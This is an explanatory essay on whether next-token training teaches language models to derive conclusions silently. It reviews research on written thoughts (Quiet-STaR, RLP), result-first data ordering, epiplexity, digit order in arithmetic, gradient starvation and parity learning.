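Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024), in *Quiet-STaR*, did this with Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it further on OpenWebMath, a collection of technical web pages, and separately on C4, a more general collection. After every token, the model wrote a short thought, for example 8 or 16 tokens long. A small added network, the mixing head, then combined the model's predictions with and without the thought. The researchers sampled several thoughts at each position, and training made a thought more likely if it raised the probability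 of the next few real tokens more than the others did.

On average, the thoughts barely improved token prediction. Most tokens became neither easier nor harder to predict, while a small share of difficult ones became much easier. The researchers had expected this, because some tokens, such as the "ing" that completes "the person is run-", take no thought to predict. The thoughts helped most where the model had to name a theorem that applied or begin a new line of a proof. In one example, the text was about to explain how to make magnesium nitride. The model wrote a thought about the reaction of magnesium with nitrogen, which made it easier to predict that the first step was heating the magnesium.

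The gain depended on the type of training text. When the model answered directly, its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 5.9% to 10.9% after training on OpenWebMath, but only to 8.1% after training on C4. This fits the researchers' expectation that technical pages contain more tokens that benefit from thought.

Zelikman and colleagues also found that without the mixing head, the model quickly learned to ignore its thoughts. With the mixing head, a thought that made the next token certain would still receive no credit if the head gave it a weight of zero. A gap in loss can therefore exist without a learning signal to close it, even when the model writes its steps down.

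A different approach is to train only on difficult tokens. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, took a 14-billion-parameter model that could already reason in writing and trained it on OmniMATH, a set of 4,428 competition mathematics problems with solutions. A smaller model estimated how uncertain the next token was at each position, and the researchers discarded the easy positions. At each remaining position, the larger model wrote eight chains of thought, each ending in a prediction. A prediction earned a reward of 1 if it matched the real text and 0 if it didn't.

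The evaluation tested the model on 200 held-out samples and counted only positions where the original model's entropy (its own expected loss) was above a threshold. The table gives the percentage of tokens predicted correctly.

| Entropy above | Original model, ordinary prediction | Original model, thinking first | Trained model, thinking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41.6 | 3.3 | 45.1 |
| 1.0 | 29.5 | 1.7 | 33.6 |
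| 1.5 | 20.4 | 1.4 | 23.8 |

The original model predicted very poorly when it thought first, probably because it had learned to solve problems in writing but had not been trained to predict the next word of someone else's solution. After training, the model that thought first was three to four points more accurate than the original model was without thinking. Some of this gain may come from familiarity with competition solutions, since the comparison doesn't include a model that had ordinary training on the same text. The gain in accuracy also can't be converted into bits of loss without knowing the models' probabilities.

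Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, use a reward that is much closer to the loss gap. At a given position, the model writes a thought c and then predicts the actual next token x. Its reward is

r = log p(x | text so far, c) − log p̄(x | text so far)

where p̄ is a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without a thought. The expected reward equals the reduction in cross-entropy that the thought provides. They trained models on mathematics and general reasoning datasets, as well as on academic papers, textbooks and web pages. In each document they chose the token at random, so they didn't favour hard ones.

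After this training, the average loss of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, fell from 1.77 to 1.50 nats per token on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and from 1.06 to 0.86 on a set of reasoning problems. These reductions are about 0.39 and 0.29 bits per token. The Wikipedia reduction is roughly 700 times the average saving in the worked example.

A reduction this large can't come only from rare conclusions. If one token in 500 accounted for all of it, the loss on each of those tokens would have to fall by an average of 135 nats, far more than a language model's usual loss on a token. Even if one token in ten accounted for it, each would have to become about 15 times as likely. The improvement must be spread widely over ordinary words, so it is unclear how much of it comes from reasoning.

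Part of the improvement may come from further training. Hatamizadeh and colleagues compare these losses with those of the original model, but not with those of a model that had continued ordinary training. They also don't make clear whether the trained model wrote thoughts during this test. If it did, the result measures the value of written thinking. If it didn't, training on thoughts improved what the model can predict in a single forward pass, which would be more relevant to silent derivation.

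Their benchmark results do include the missing control, which is ordinary training on the same tokens. Across a group of mathematics and science tests, the small model averaged 30.3% originally, 30.9% after ordinary training and 36.0% after training with thoughts. Rewarding useful thoughts therefore improved its reasoning by more than the extra text did, although we can't tell from this where the lower loss on Wikipedia came from.

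### Why these gains are not the loss gap

A written thought adds a lot of sequential computation. If a 30-layer network writes a 1,000-token thought, its last prediction can depend on up to 30,000 layer computations in sequence, compared with 30 in one forward pass. A derivation that needs that many tokens may be useful for predicting text and yet be impossible in a single forward pass. Long thoughts also seem to have been necessary in *RLP*. With thoughts limited to 64 tokens, the small model averaged 11.5% on the benchmarks, below the 34.0% it had scored before training. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, it averaged 42.2%.

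The comparison also starts from the wrong baseline. Let W be the family of predictors that may write out their steps. The gap relevant to silent derivation is H_S − H_D, but an experiment that compares thinking first with ordinary prediction is closer to measuring H_D − H_W, because ordinary prediction already includes whatever the model derives silently. If a model became excellent at silent derivation, the experiment would find a smaller gain from writing out its thoughts. The small average gain in *Quiet-STaR* could therefore mean that most tokens need no derivation, that Mistral already did some of it silently, or that its short thoughts weren't very good. Zelikman and colleagues note that thoughts would give no advantage to a model that already predicted text optimally.

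The thoughts that models write don't always derive a conclusion either. In a sample that Dong and colleagues published, the model has to continue the phrase "go over some" in a lesson about vectors. Its thought covers common continuations, such as "examples", "steps" and "methods", and what educational texts usually do after explaining a formula. In a sample from Hatamizadeh and colleagues, the text is a news story about a school ornament competition, and the model's thought predicts that the next sentence will probably add a detail about the contest in a neutral tone. Both thoughts are sensible, but they use surface cues and priors more carefully rather than derive a conclusion. This may be why training with thoughts can help with so many ordinary words.

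The measured benefit of thinking also depends on which tokens are tested. Suppose 10% of tokens are hard enough to pass a filter, and thinking lowers the loss by 0.3 bits on each of them and by nothing elsewhere. The average reduction over all text is then 0.03 bits, a tenth of the reported figure. High entropy is a poor guide to which tokens need reasoning, because an entropy filter keeps both tokens that take a calculation to predict and tokens where the writer could have chosen any of five synonyms.

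Training a model to predict with thoughts and then removing them is one way to get closer to silent derivation. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) does this in stages, from easier to harder forms of reasoning, and uses reinforcement learning in the final stage to return the model to ordinary next-token prediction. Any gain that remains must come from computation within a forward pass. To credit it to silent derivation, one would also need to compare it with the gain from ordinary training on the same text and check that it isn't just better use of cues.

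### Where the last reductions in loss come from

As developers make models larger and train them on more text, the loss keeps falling, but more slowly. One view is that the later reductions must come from reasoning, because the model has already learned the easy patterns. The rival view is that they come from rarer facts, such as the names of small-town mayors.

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay about GPT-3, the writer Gwern describes a mechanism that supports the first view. He argues that neural networks are "lazy", in that the parts that memorize data or use superficial features learn fastest. With enough varied data, parts that have learned something more abstract overtake them. For example, a network could probably store tens of thousands of individual sums in the space that a general method for addition takes up, so at first storing sums is the better use of that space. But stored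 sums can't cover all the arithmetic on the internet, and eventually the simplest way to predict it accurately is to do the arithmetic.

This works when one procedure covers many cases, as column addition does. The world's roughly 200 capital cities follow no rule, so a table of capitals is the best a network can do. Drug trial results are somewhere in between, because there are many of them but the statistics predict each one only roughly. So Gwern's mechanism makes derivation likely for some text and gives little reason to expect it for the rest.

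Models can also learn a general method before they memorize. The small networks in *Reason to Rote* learned to add first and then memorized the false sums, so the last reduction in their training loss came from memorizing exceptions. Those networks saw the same false sums many times, which is unusual for web text, but the experiment shows that a late reduction in loss can come entirely from memorization.

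The shape of the loss curve can't show whether a model reasons, because the loss can fall smoothly either way. If the r-th most common fact accounts for a share of factual tokens proportional to 1/r^(1+α), a model that knows only the n most common facts misses a share proportional to about n^(−α). When α is 0.1, each tenfold increase in the number of facts learned reduces that share by 21%, so the loss would keep falling smoothly without any reasoning. The same calculation works for reasoning procedures if some are useful more often than others.

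The evidence that size helps with rare facts is more direct, because Kandpal and colleagues and others have measured it. Yet rare facts may not explain much of the loss, since the comparison of number formats showed that a model can be much worse at recalling such facts with almost no increase in its overall loss. Many of the late reductions in loss may also come from slightly better prediction of ordinary wording, which would involve neither reasoning nor facts. The widespread improvement on Wikipedia in *RLP* makes this plausible.

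The two views can also be hard to tell apart in a particular prediction. In *Quiet-STaR*, the thoughts the model generated often helped where recalling information was useful. To predict the name of a theorem, a model has to remember that the theorem exists, but it may also have to work out that the theorem applies. A larger model could improve at either the recall or the reasoning.

In one sense, the claim about reasoning is true by definition. Once a model's loss has fallen to H_S, shortcuts can't lower it further, so any further reduction must come from something else. The loss gap is the reduction that derivation can provide. But this applies only to the last possible reductions, and current models are still learning rare facts and cues. The definition leaves open whether models will begin to derive before they exhaust the shortcuts, and whether they will begin before developers stop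 training them.

The late reductions in loss might matter a great deal even if they are tiny. *larger language models may disappoint you*, a skeptical post about scaling, considers a scenario in which most of the abilities people want come from removing the last small amount of loss above the entropy of text. The difference could be too small to distinguish from sampling noise. Interconnects' *metaphors for what scaling may solve* is more hopeful, arguing that the last few tokens a model gets wrong can decide whether it solves a hard problem. If a solution depends on five critical tokens, raising accuracy on each from 90% to 97% raises the chance of getting all five right from 59% to 86%. In a solution of 200 tokens, the average loss would fall by only about 0.007 bits per token. The improvement is valuable to the user, but next-token training doesn't give those five tokens any extra weight.

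Sampling noise is less of a problem if researchers measure loss only on the conclusions. In the worked example, if derivation fails only in cases where the cues fail too, about 40 conclusions are enough for the gap to exceed twice its standard error. In an average over all text, differences between the two models on the other 499 tokens in every 500 would probably hide the gap. Researchers could compare the losses of a smaller and a larger model separately on rare facts, on ordinary wording, and on conclusions that follow from premises in the text. They would also need to change the premises of those conclusions and check that the larger model's advantage remained.

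## What changes when the same data puts the answer first

Researchers can rearrange a text so that its conclusion comes before or after its grounds, while the facts in it stay the same. For a predictor with unlimited computation, the order makes no difference to the total loss. If X is the grounds and Y is the conclusion, Shannon's chain rule gives

H(X) + H(Y | X) = H(X, Y) = H(Y) + H(X | Y)

where H is the entropy, the lowest average loss that any predictor can reach. Whatever a predictor saves on the conclusion by seeing the grounds first, it could save on the grounds by seeing the conclusion first. A predictor with limited computation may manage only one of these savings.

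### Multiplying and factoring

Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024), in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, tested this on the product of two primes. They generated 100 million strings, each listing two primes below 100,000, the smaller one first, and then their product. They trained one model the size of GPT-2 Medium to predict the strings in the normal direction, and an identical model to predict them backwards, from the product to the larger prime to the smaller one. The table gives the losses in nats.

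| | Smaller prime | Larger prime | Product | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primes first, best possible | 8.98 | 8.67 | 0 | 17.6 |
| Primes first, trained model | 8.98 | 8.67 | 4.55 | 22.2 |
| Product first, best possible | 0 | 0 | 17.64 | 17.6 |
| Product first, trained model | 0.02 | 8.41 | 21.56 | 30.0 |

The first model learned to multiply, though imperfectly. The product fully determines the larger prime, but having the product lowered the second model's loss on that prime by only 0.57 nats, less than one bit. Given both the product and the larger prime, the second model predicted the smaller prime almost perfectly, so it had learned to divide.

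This experiment tests a small version of Yudkowsky's list of products followed by their factors by training a model on it, and the model didn't learn to factor. The products have at most ten digits, so an ordinary computer could factor them almost instantly by trying small primes one after another. A forward pass has too few layers to try that many primes in sequence. The experiment doesn't show whether the layers could have carried out some other method that training failed to find.

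### Time-bounded entropy and epiplexity

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define two quantities that can depend on the order. Imagine sending someone a dataset X in two parts, a program P that predicts the data and a record of everything the program fails to predict. Among all programs that run within a time limit T, choose the one that makes the whole message shortest on average:

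P* = argmin { |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)] }

Here |P| is the program's length in bits, and the other term is its expected loss on the dataset. The lengths of the two parts are

S_T(X) = |P*|  and  H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

H_T is the time-bounded entropy, the part of the data that stays unpredictable within the given compute budget. S_T is the epiplexity, the amount of structure that the best predictor must store. A neural network stores this structure in its weights. Xu and colleagues' usable information limits only the computation used for prediction, whereas Finzi and colleagues' budget also covers training.

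Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from training runs. Their rough method adds up how far the loss at each training step was above the final loss. The sum is small if the loss drops at once or never drops, and large if the loss keeps falling for a long time, because the model is still learning from the data. A slower, more rigorous method, in which one model learns from another, usually gives a figure several times lower but tends to rank datasets similarly.

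Cellular automata illustrate the difference. Here, a cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1. Each cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Models had to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps. For rule 15, which produces a repeating pattern, the loss fell quickly and then levelled off. For rule 30, which is chaotic, the loss never fell, so the time-bounded entropy was as high as possible and the epiplexity was about zero. For rule 54, which produces moving patterns that collide, the loss fell slowly throughout training, and the epiplexity was high.

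Making text harder to predict therefore doesn't by itself teach a model anything. If a conclusion is too hard to derive, it is effectively noise during training, like the encrypted moves in Christiano's game. High epiplexity doesn't prove that a model derives conclusions either, because a table of capital cities stored in the program also counts as structure, even though a model uses it only for recall.

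### Functions that are hard to reverse

A one-way permutation f turns each string of n bits into a different string of n bits. It is quick to compute, but no efficient program can recover the input from the output more than a negligible fraction of the time. Cryptographers have good reason to think such functions exist, though nobody has proved it. Let X be a random string and let Y = f(X). Assuming that f is one-way, Finzi and colleagues prove

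H_Poly(X | Y) + H_Poly(Y) > H_Poly(Y | X) + H_Poly(X) + ω(log n)

"Poly" means the time limit grows no faster than some fixed power of n, and ω(log n) eventually exceeds any multiple of log n. In words, the pair is less predictable for any efficient predictor when the output comes first, and the difference grows with the length of the strings.

The proof compares the terms one by one. X and Y are each uniformly random on their own, so each contributes about n bits of loss. A short program can compute Y from X, so the loss on Y given X is close to zero. In the other direction, if a program given Y assigns the correct X an average probability of ε, its average loss is at least log(1/ε). Sampling one guess from this program would recover X with probability ε. If f is one-way, ε must therefore be negligible, which makes the loss large.

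The theorem covers only unpredictability. It doesn't show that a learner gains more structure from the harder order, and with a perfect one-way function the learner may gain none.

Finzi and colleagues also tried rule 30 in both directions, this time over eight steps. Under this rule, a cell becomes 1 if its left neighbour is 1 and both the cell and its right neighbour are 0, or if the left neighbour is 0 and at least one of the other two is 1. Computing each cell of the next row requires checking only three cells. Working backwards requires finding a whole row that would produce the later one. When the starting row came first, the model's loss reached the Shannon entropy, the best possible value. When the final row came first, the loss stayed above that value at every row length they report. Rule 30 is only conjectured to be one-way, so this result illustrates the theorem but is not an instance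 of it.

### Chess games with the final board first

Their chess experiment is closer to natural data. They took records of human games from the website Lichess and wrote each game in two ways, once with the moves before a one-line code for the final position, and once with the code before the moves. They trained models with 1 million to 160 million parameters on about 5 billion tokens of each version.

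A model given the moves first can find the final board by tracking the pieces, but if the board comes first, it has to predict moves that lead there. In a game that Finzi and colleagues print as an example, Black's knight went from b8 to c6, back to b8, and then to d7. The final board shows the knight only on d7, which it could have reached in one move. However, the position code also includes a move counter. Black's pieces could have reached their squares in eight moves, so a model that used the counter to work out that Black had made more could infer that some piece had taken a detour.

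The board-first data gave higher loss and higher epiplexity. At small compute budgets, the two orders gave about the same results. Finzi and colleagues think that models with little compute learn only surface statistics common to both orders, such as which moves are popular, and that the harder order makes a difference once a model has learned these. That would fit the skeptic's view that models learn shortcuts first, but it would also mean that models with more compute go on to learn something else. The measurements don't test this explanation directly, and small models may also be poor at using a board that appeared hundreds of characters earlier.

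To test whether the extra structure was useful, the researchers took two 10-million-parameter models, one trained on each order, and trained them further on 50,000 examples of two new tasks. The models were equally accurate at solving difficult chess puzzles. The board-first model was significantly more accurate at sorting positions into nine classes according to how strongly the chess program Stockfish favoured one side.

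This is the best evidence that putting the answer first can make a model learn more, but the format of the tasks may explain part of it. In the evaluation task, the model is given a board and then has to predict a class. The board-first model was trained throughout to predict what follows a board, while the moves-first model saw boards only at the end of a game, with nothing after them to predict. The moves-first model may have learned just as much about positions but had less practice at reading them from the code. The puzzles consist of move sequences, which should if anything suit the moves-first model, so the tie there counts slightly in favour of the board-first one. Testing both models on the evaluation task with each position given as the moves that led to it would separate what they learned about positions from how much practice they had at reading the code.

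The final board, like Shlomi's header "White wins", makes the model work back from a known outcome. The model predicts the board itself using only a prior over boards. Even if this training builds better representations of chess, it never requires the model to derive the result silently before it appears, which is what the argument from result-first text is about.

### Inferring what the text leaves out

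Finzi and colleagues' other experiments hide some of the grounds for the conclusion. They are motivated by Sutskever's example of a murder mystery, where the novelist can choose the murderer first and write the clues to fit, without making the inference the reader needs.

In the harder version, the model saw a starting row of 32 cells with the first h missing, where h ranged from 0 to 5, and had to predict the row after four steps of rule 30. With five cells missing, there are 32 possible starting rows. A model could run all of them forward and discard those that don't match the output cells as they appear. Once only one remains, the rest of the output is certain.

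The total loss on the output row settled at h bits, the minimum possible because the visible cells reveal nothing about the missing ones. But the compute needed to reach that minimum grew exponentially with h. Each additional missing cell doubles the number of candidates, which would explain the growth if the model were trying them all. Finzi and colleagues infer this strategy from the growth in compute and did not trace it in the network. The measured epiplexity also rose with the number of missing cells.

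The easier version used random sequences built from eight symbols, in which the probability of each symbol depended on the one before it. The model saw a table of these probabilities with some entries missing and then predicted a sequence of 512 symbols. It first learned to read the available entries, and later learned to estimate the missing ones by counting how often each symbol had followed another so far in the sequence. Epiplexity was highest when the table was partly complete, because the model then needed both methods. The model therefore learned to estimate probabilities, which the program that generated its training data never did.

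Both experiments support premise 3 of the argument from result-first text, at least for text made to fit it. They also give an idea of how much computation the inference takes. A model can consider every candidate when there are 32, but 40 missing bits would leave about a trillion. The model can learn from such text only if there is an easier method of inference, such as counting.

More structure doesn't always mean more derivation, either. Finzi and colleagues trained models to predict 64 steps of rule 54, either directly or by writing out 15 intermediate rows before the last one. With enough compute, the models that wrote intermediate rows suddenly had the shorter description and the lower epiplexity, probably because they had learned to apply the simple rule repeatedly. The models that predicted the last row directly couldn't do that, and the researchers think these models learned to recognize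 moving patterns and predict their collisions, which takes more structure and gives only approximate answers. So a model that has to answer without writing steps may learn a lot of structure because it can't carry out the derivation.

### Which digit of a sum comes first

In arithmetic, the same comparison can be made digit by digit. We normally write the leading digit of a sum first, although it can depend on every other digit. For example, 4,444 plus 5,555 is 9,999, but 4,445 plus 5,555 is 10,000. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) had models write the last digit first. Each digit then depends only on the two digits above it and the carry, which makes addition simpler to learn. *RevOrder* (2024) counts the intermediate digits a model has to work out in sequence before it can write the next digit of the answer. This count can grow in proportion to the length of the numbers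 in the ordinary order, but is never more than one in the reversed order.

Later work found that neither order is always better. *Training LLMs Beyond Next Token Prediction* (2025) compared them on several arithmetic tasks. Average accuracy was 75% in the ordinary order, 86% in reverse, and 95% when the model wrote the most informative digits first. Accuracy in the ordinary and reversed orders was nearly equal on logarithms and three-digit addition (99.3% and 99.8% for addition), but differed much more on puzzles about how many chickens and rabbits have a given number of heads and legs (85% and 97%). *Discovering Learning-Friendly Generation Orders for Sequential Computation* (2025) searched for good orders automatically. On tasks where each step builds on earlier ones, the right order raised the success rate from about 10% to 100%.

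*Shattered Compositionality* (2026) complicates the explanation. In its experiments, small transformers added four numbers between 0 and 999. They generally learned the higher digits first, even when they had to write the units digit first. In some runs with this reversed output, the error on the units digit stayed high throughout training.

A likely reason is that the leading digit of the sum can be estimated from partial information. The hundreds digits alone give the sum to within about 400, which is often enough to determine the thousands digit. The units digit can't be estimated this way, because even with three of the four units digits, all ten answers are equally likely. Writing the last digit first makes each step easy for a person who already knows how to add, but a network that learns by small improvements can make more progress on the leading digit at first. The order that suits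 a derivation may therefore differ from the order in which a network can learn it.

### Whole languages backwards

Papadopoulos and colleagues also compared directions on ordinary text by training pairs of identical models on web pages, one to predict the next token and the other the previous one. For English, their 405-million-parameter models had a final loss of 2.880 nats per token forwards and 2.902 backwards (0.76% higher). For French, the losses were 2.788 and 2.862 (2.65% higher). The forward models did better in every language they tested, and the advantage persisted when they built the tokens from reversed text.

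The difference between the forward and backward models depended on long-range connections. It grew as the context lengthened from 16 to 512 tokens, and it nearly disappeared in small models. With 5 million parameters, the backward model was 0.15% worse in French and slightly better in English. This resembles the chess result, where the order mattered only once the models had enough compute.

Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that a simple rule often has a complicated inverse. In their artificial languages, mappings were easier to learn when each output bit depended on few input bits, and reversing such a mapping typically makes each bit depend on more of the others. They speculate that people pass on languages with simple forward rules because they can teach those languages to each other. The artificial examples make this plausible, but they don't show that it is why English is harder to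 predict backwards.

By contrast, Sahasrabudhe (2025) emphasizes in *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* that the training loss does not depend on direction, because it assigns a corpus and its reversal the same likelihood. In his view, this explains why models trained on reversed text can perform about as well as normal ones, as the reversed neuroscience models did. This is compatible with the measured differences between directions, because the symmetry holds for perfect predictors and the differences show how far trained models depart from it. *LEDOM* (2025), which describes a language model trained from right to left, likewise notes that both directions have the same theoretical optimum but lead to different internal representations.

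These differences in loss don't show which direction teaches a model more. *What Makes the Preferred Thinking Direction for LLMs in Multiple-choice Questions?* (2025) compared models trained in the two directions and found that the direction with the lower conditional entropy usually gave higher accuracy, though not on two sets of commonsense and science questions. In Finzi and colleagues' work on chess, the order with the higher loss gave better results. The two findings are compatible because the multiple-choice study examined which direction suits a given task, while Finzi and colleagues trained on one task and tested on another.

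Reading every token backwards is also very different from putting the conclusion first, because it reverses the grammar as well as the argument. An abstract that opens with its result still has its words in the normal order. The 0.76% for English is an average over all tokens, and most of it may come from sentences that contain no conclusion.

### From chess boards to headlines

The chess result should transfer best to text in which a conclusion tightly restricts what follows. Mathematical writing usually states a theorem before its proof. The proof has to end at the theorem, much as the chess moves have to end at the given board, so a model that can work backward from the theorem will predict the next step better. A school solution that begins "The answer is 12" and then counts pencils in boxes is less restricted by its answer. Three boxes of four become more likely than three boxes of five,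 but many other solutions would also give 12.

A news story resembles the chess data even less. Its opening paragraph often paraphrases the headline, so the model can predict much of it by copying. Later details, such as a witness's name or the number of damaged houses, can't be derived from the headline. In the chess data, a model can work out the position from the moves if they come first, but a news story may not include the evidence for its headline, whether the headline comes first or last.

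An abstract is a mixture of these. The background and methods normally come before the result, so they can serve as premises for it, while the full paper comes after the abstract and has to agree with it. Once an abstract has stated that a drug reduced relapse, a model should expect the results table to show a lower relapse rate for the treatment group. This requires understanding the sentence but little derivation, whereas predicting the actual rates would require much more.

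The closest test in prose comes from distillation, in which a small student model learns from a larger model's text. *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (2024) trained students on questions with answer labels and written reasons, and varied which came first. Students trained with the label first did better than those trained with the reasons first. The label-first students could also stop after the label, so they answered without writing any reasoning.

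This fits the idea that a model can learn from reasons that appear after a conclusion and then use what it learned without writing it out. But the reasons may have helped only because the students learned to associate certain words in the question with the right label, which would be a better surface cue. These students also learned from reasons that a larger model had written for each question, whereas much result-first text on the web gives no reasons, or gives them on another page. One could measure how much order matters in such text by training two models from scratch on the same scientific papers, one with the abstracts at the start and the other with them at the end, and then testing both on new experiments with altered premises.

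## Why a working shortcut can keep the derivation from being learned

Christiano's encrypted game showed that a large loss gap can exist with practically no learning signal. For ordinary conclusions, the strength of that signal depends on how much the shortcut already predicts and whether a partly learned derivation is useful.

### What a shortcut leaves to learn

Take a conclusion with two possible outcomes, such as "reduced" (y = 1) and "did not reduce" (y = 0). The model adds up its evidence into a score s and turns the score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Suppose one part of the score is w × z, where z is a feature that the network computes and w is the weight it gives to that feature. The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to s is p − y for either outcome. A gradient step therefore changes w in proportion to

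average of (y − p) × z

This is the outcome minus the predicted probability, multiplied by the feature z. If z is 1 when a statistical calculation favours success and −1 when it favours failure, the formula gives how strongly training pushes the model to rely on that calculation.

A shortcut is calibrated if outcomes it gives a 90% probability happen 90% of the time. Among cases that get the same prediction from a calibrated shortcut, the error y − p averages zero. Training therefore doesn't strengthen a feature that only repeats the cue, and it strengthens the calculation only if the calculation helps predict the errors the shortcut still makes.

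Suppose a calibrated shortcut always gives 90% to the outcome it favours. In the 90% of cases where it is right, the error is 0.1, which adds 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 to the average error. In the 10% where it is wrong, the error is 0.9, which also adds 0.09. So half of the total error comes from the tenth of cases in which the shortcut fails. If the calculation is always right, the push toward the calculation is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. With no shortcut and a probability of 50% throughout, the push would be 0.5, so the shortcut removes nearly two thirds of it.

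The same arithmetic works for a derivation that is right only 60% of the time, if its mistakes are unrelated to the shortcut's.

| Accuracy of the shortcut | Push toward a perfect derivation | Push toward one that is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.100 |
| 80% | 0.320 | 0.064 |
| 90% | 0.180 | 0.036 |
| 99% | 0.020 | 0.004 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

Even the push of 0.036 is distinguishable from chance variation after about 270 conclusions, when it exceeds twice its standard error. The batch of six million tokens in the earlier worked example contained about 12,000 conclusions. A shortcut that fails one time in ten therefore leaves a detectable signal, contrary to a skeptic's claim that a good shortcut removes it. The prior for published antidepressant trials, which is right 87% of the time, leaves a push of up to 0.23.

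The derivation's accuracy matters most on the exceptions, where the shortcut fails. If a derivation is right exactly when the shortcut is right, the two contributions cancel and the push is zero, even though the derivation is 90% accurate. A model that reasons well about why drugs succeed gains little over the prior unless it can also tell which trials will fail.

The formula also assumes that the network already computes z. Early in training it doesn't, and gradient updates have to build the calculation by changing weights deep inside the network. The push on each of these weights θ is the average of (y − p) × ∂s/∂θ, where ∂s/∂θ is how much the score s changes per small change in θ. The errors (y − p) are the same as before, but to build the calculation, small changes to its unfinished form have to move the score in the right direction more often than in the wrong one.

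### Shortcuts that never fail

The training signal for learning the derivation disappears when a shortcut fits every example. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) discusses a thought experiment about a chess book that marks the best move in each game with a red arrow. A network trained on the book can learn to play chess or learn to follow the arrows, which is much simpler. Once it follows the arrows, its errors are close to zero, so further training does almost nothing to teach it chess.

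*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for a mild effect in which frequent features reduce the gradient for rarer ones, so the network learns the rarer ones more slowly. Pezeshki and colleagues show how the effect can become severe. They trained a small network to tell apart two crescent-shaped groups of points. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate them, and the network relied almost entirely on the horizontal coordinate, even after longer training. In the original arrangement, the horizontal coordinate failed on some points, and those failures pushed the network to learn the vertical one too.

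Pezeshki and colleagues also trained networks to tell low handwritten digits from high ones. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so the shape of the digit could predict at most 75% of them. The digit's colour matched the label in 90% of one part of the training images and 80% of the other, but in only 10% of the test images. An ordinary network got 23.7% of the test images right, compared with 73% for one trained without colour. Adding a penalty on large scores, which limits how confidently the network can predict from colour, raised the ordinary network's result to 68.4%. They argue that the network with the penalty still learned the colour but learned the shape as well. They tuned the penalty with access to the test images, so the size of the improvement is not a fair estimate.

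The ordinary network did worse than the formula seems to predict, given that colour failed in at least a tenth of the training images. It had probably memorized some of these exceptions as individual images, so they no longer pushed it to use the shape. Its training accuracy was 91.1%, but if the two parts of the data are equally large, colour is right only about 85% of the time, and adding the shape can't raise that figure because the shape is less reliable.

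A shortcut can keep the derivation from being learned in this way only if the shortcut has no exceptions or the data repeat often enough for the model to memorize them. Usually neither condition holds for an ordinary abstract, which appears about once and has cues that often fail. Both are more likely to hold for popular quiz questions, which many pages copy.

### A gap with no slope

Parity is the standard example of a conclusion for which partial reasoning is useless. The parity of k bits is whether the number of 1s among them is odd or even. If you know 49 out of 50 random bits, the parity of all 50 is still equally likely to be odd or even. The formula gives a push of exactly zero to every feature that depends on fewer than 50 bits. In a majority vote among three people, by contrast, a single vote predicts the result 75% of the time, and a network that has learned to read one vote can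 still improve by reading the others.

A network that must find which of the 50 bits matter has about 10¹⁵ subsets to consider, and only one of them helps predict the answer. Yet the gap in loss between guessing and knowing the rule is a full bit per answer. Unlike an encrypted message, parity is easy to compute once you know the rule. A transformer with very few layers can represent it, so the only obstacle is learning it.

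In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on a mixture of short and long solutions to this problem. Every solution began with 50 random bits. The short ones then gave only the parity of those bits, while the long ones gave the running parity after each bit, ending with the same answer. Each step of a long solution needs only the previous result and one more bit.

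The models learned the long solutions quickly but learned nothing from the short ones. When a quarter of the training sequences were long, a model trained on nearly 13 million sequences wrote a long solution a quarter of the time and got those answers right. The rest of the time it answered immediately and was right half the time, no better than chance. Its overall accuracy was therefore 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 50% = 62.5%.

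This is an important negative result for the argument from result-first text. The same model had learned a complete method for the problem and used it whenever it wrote out the steps. Training on millions of bare answers still didn't teach it to carry out that method internally, without writing the steps.

If the model always chose its most likely next token, it wrote long solutions only when they made up more than a third of the data. This threshold comes from how the solutions start and has little to do with reasoning. Every long solution starts with the first bit, because the running parity after one bit is that bit, and half of the short solutions start with the same symbol by chance. If the share of long solutions is q, a solution that starts with this symbol continues with probability 2q/(1 + q), which exceeds one half when q is greater than 1/3.

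Tsilivis and colleagues then rewarded correct answers with reinforcement learning, and accuracy rose from chance to 100% after a handful of updates. Long solutions were always right and short ones were right half the time, so the reward raised the share of long ones. In the simplest version, that share went from 25% to 40% and then to 57%. The model improved by writing long solutions more often, not by learning to answer without writing out the steps.

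With only 11 or 12 bits, ordinary next-token training eventually learned parity. The failure at 50 bits is therefore due to a shortage of examples, but no realistic amount of text would supply enough. Random bits are also a worst case. The researchers repeated the experiment with Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model from Meta, using school mathematics problems, only 5% of which came with written steps. Accuracy rose during ordinary training but levelled off below what full written solutions achieve. The model's answers also grew longer as it improved, so at least some of the gain probably came from written steps.

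### The first station on the line

Partial reasoning doesn't help a model solve parity. It would help in Nagarajan and Bachmann's path-star task, but the model can predict the later tokens with a shortcut, which keeps it from learning that reasoning.

A model could be asked to write the route from a central station to one terminus on a railway map where several lines leave the centre and never meet again. It is given the names of both stations and every pair of neighbouring stations, in random order. A person would start at the terminus, find the station before it, and continue back to the centre. This takes no search, because each station on a line has only one neighbour in that direction.

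During training, the model sees the true preceding stations whenever it predicts the next one. To predict the third station, it only has to find the second in the list and copy the station that follows it. Nagarajan and Bachmann call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer. The cheat works for every station except the first after the centre, where the model has to choose between the lines.

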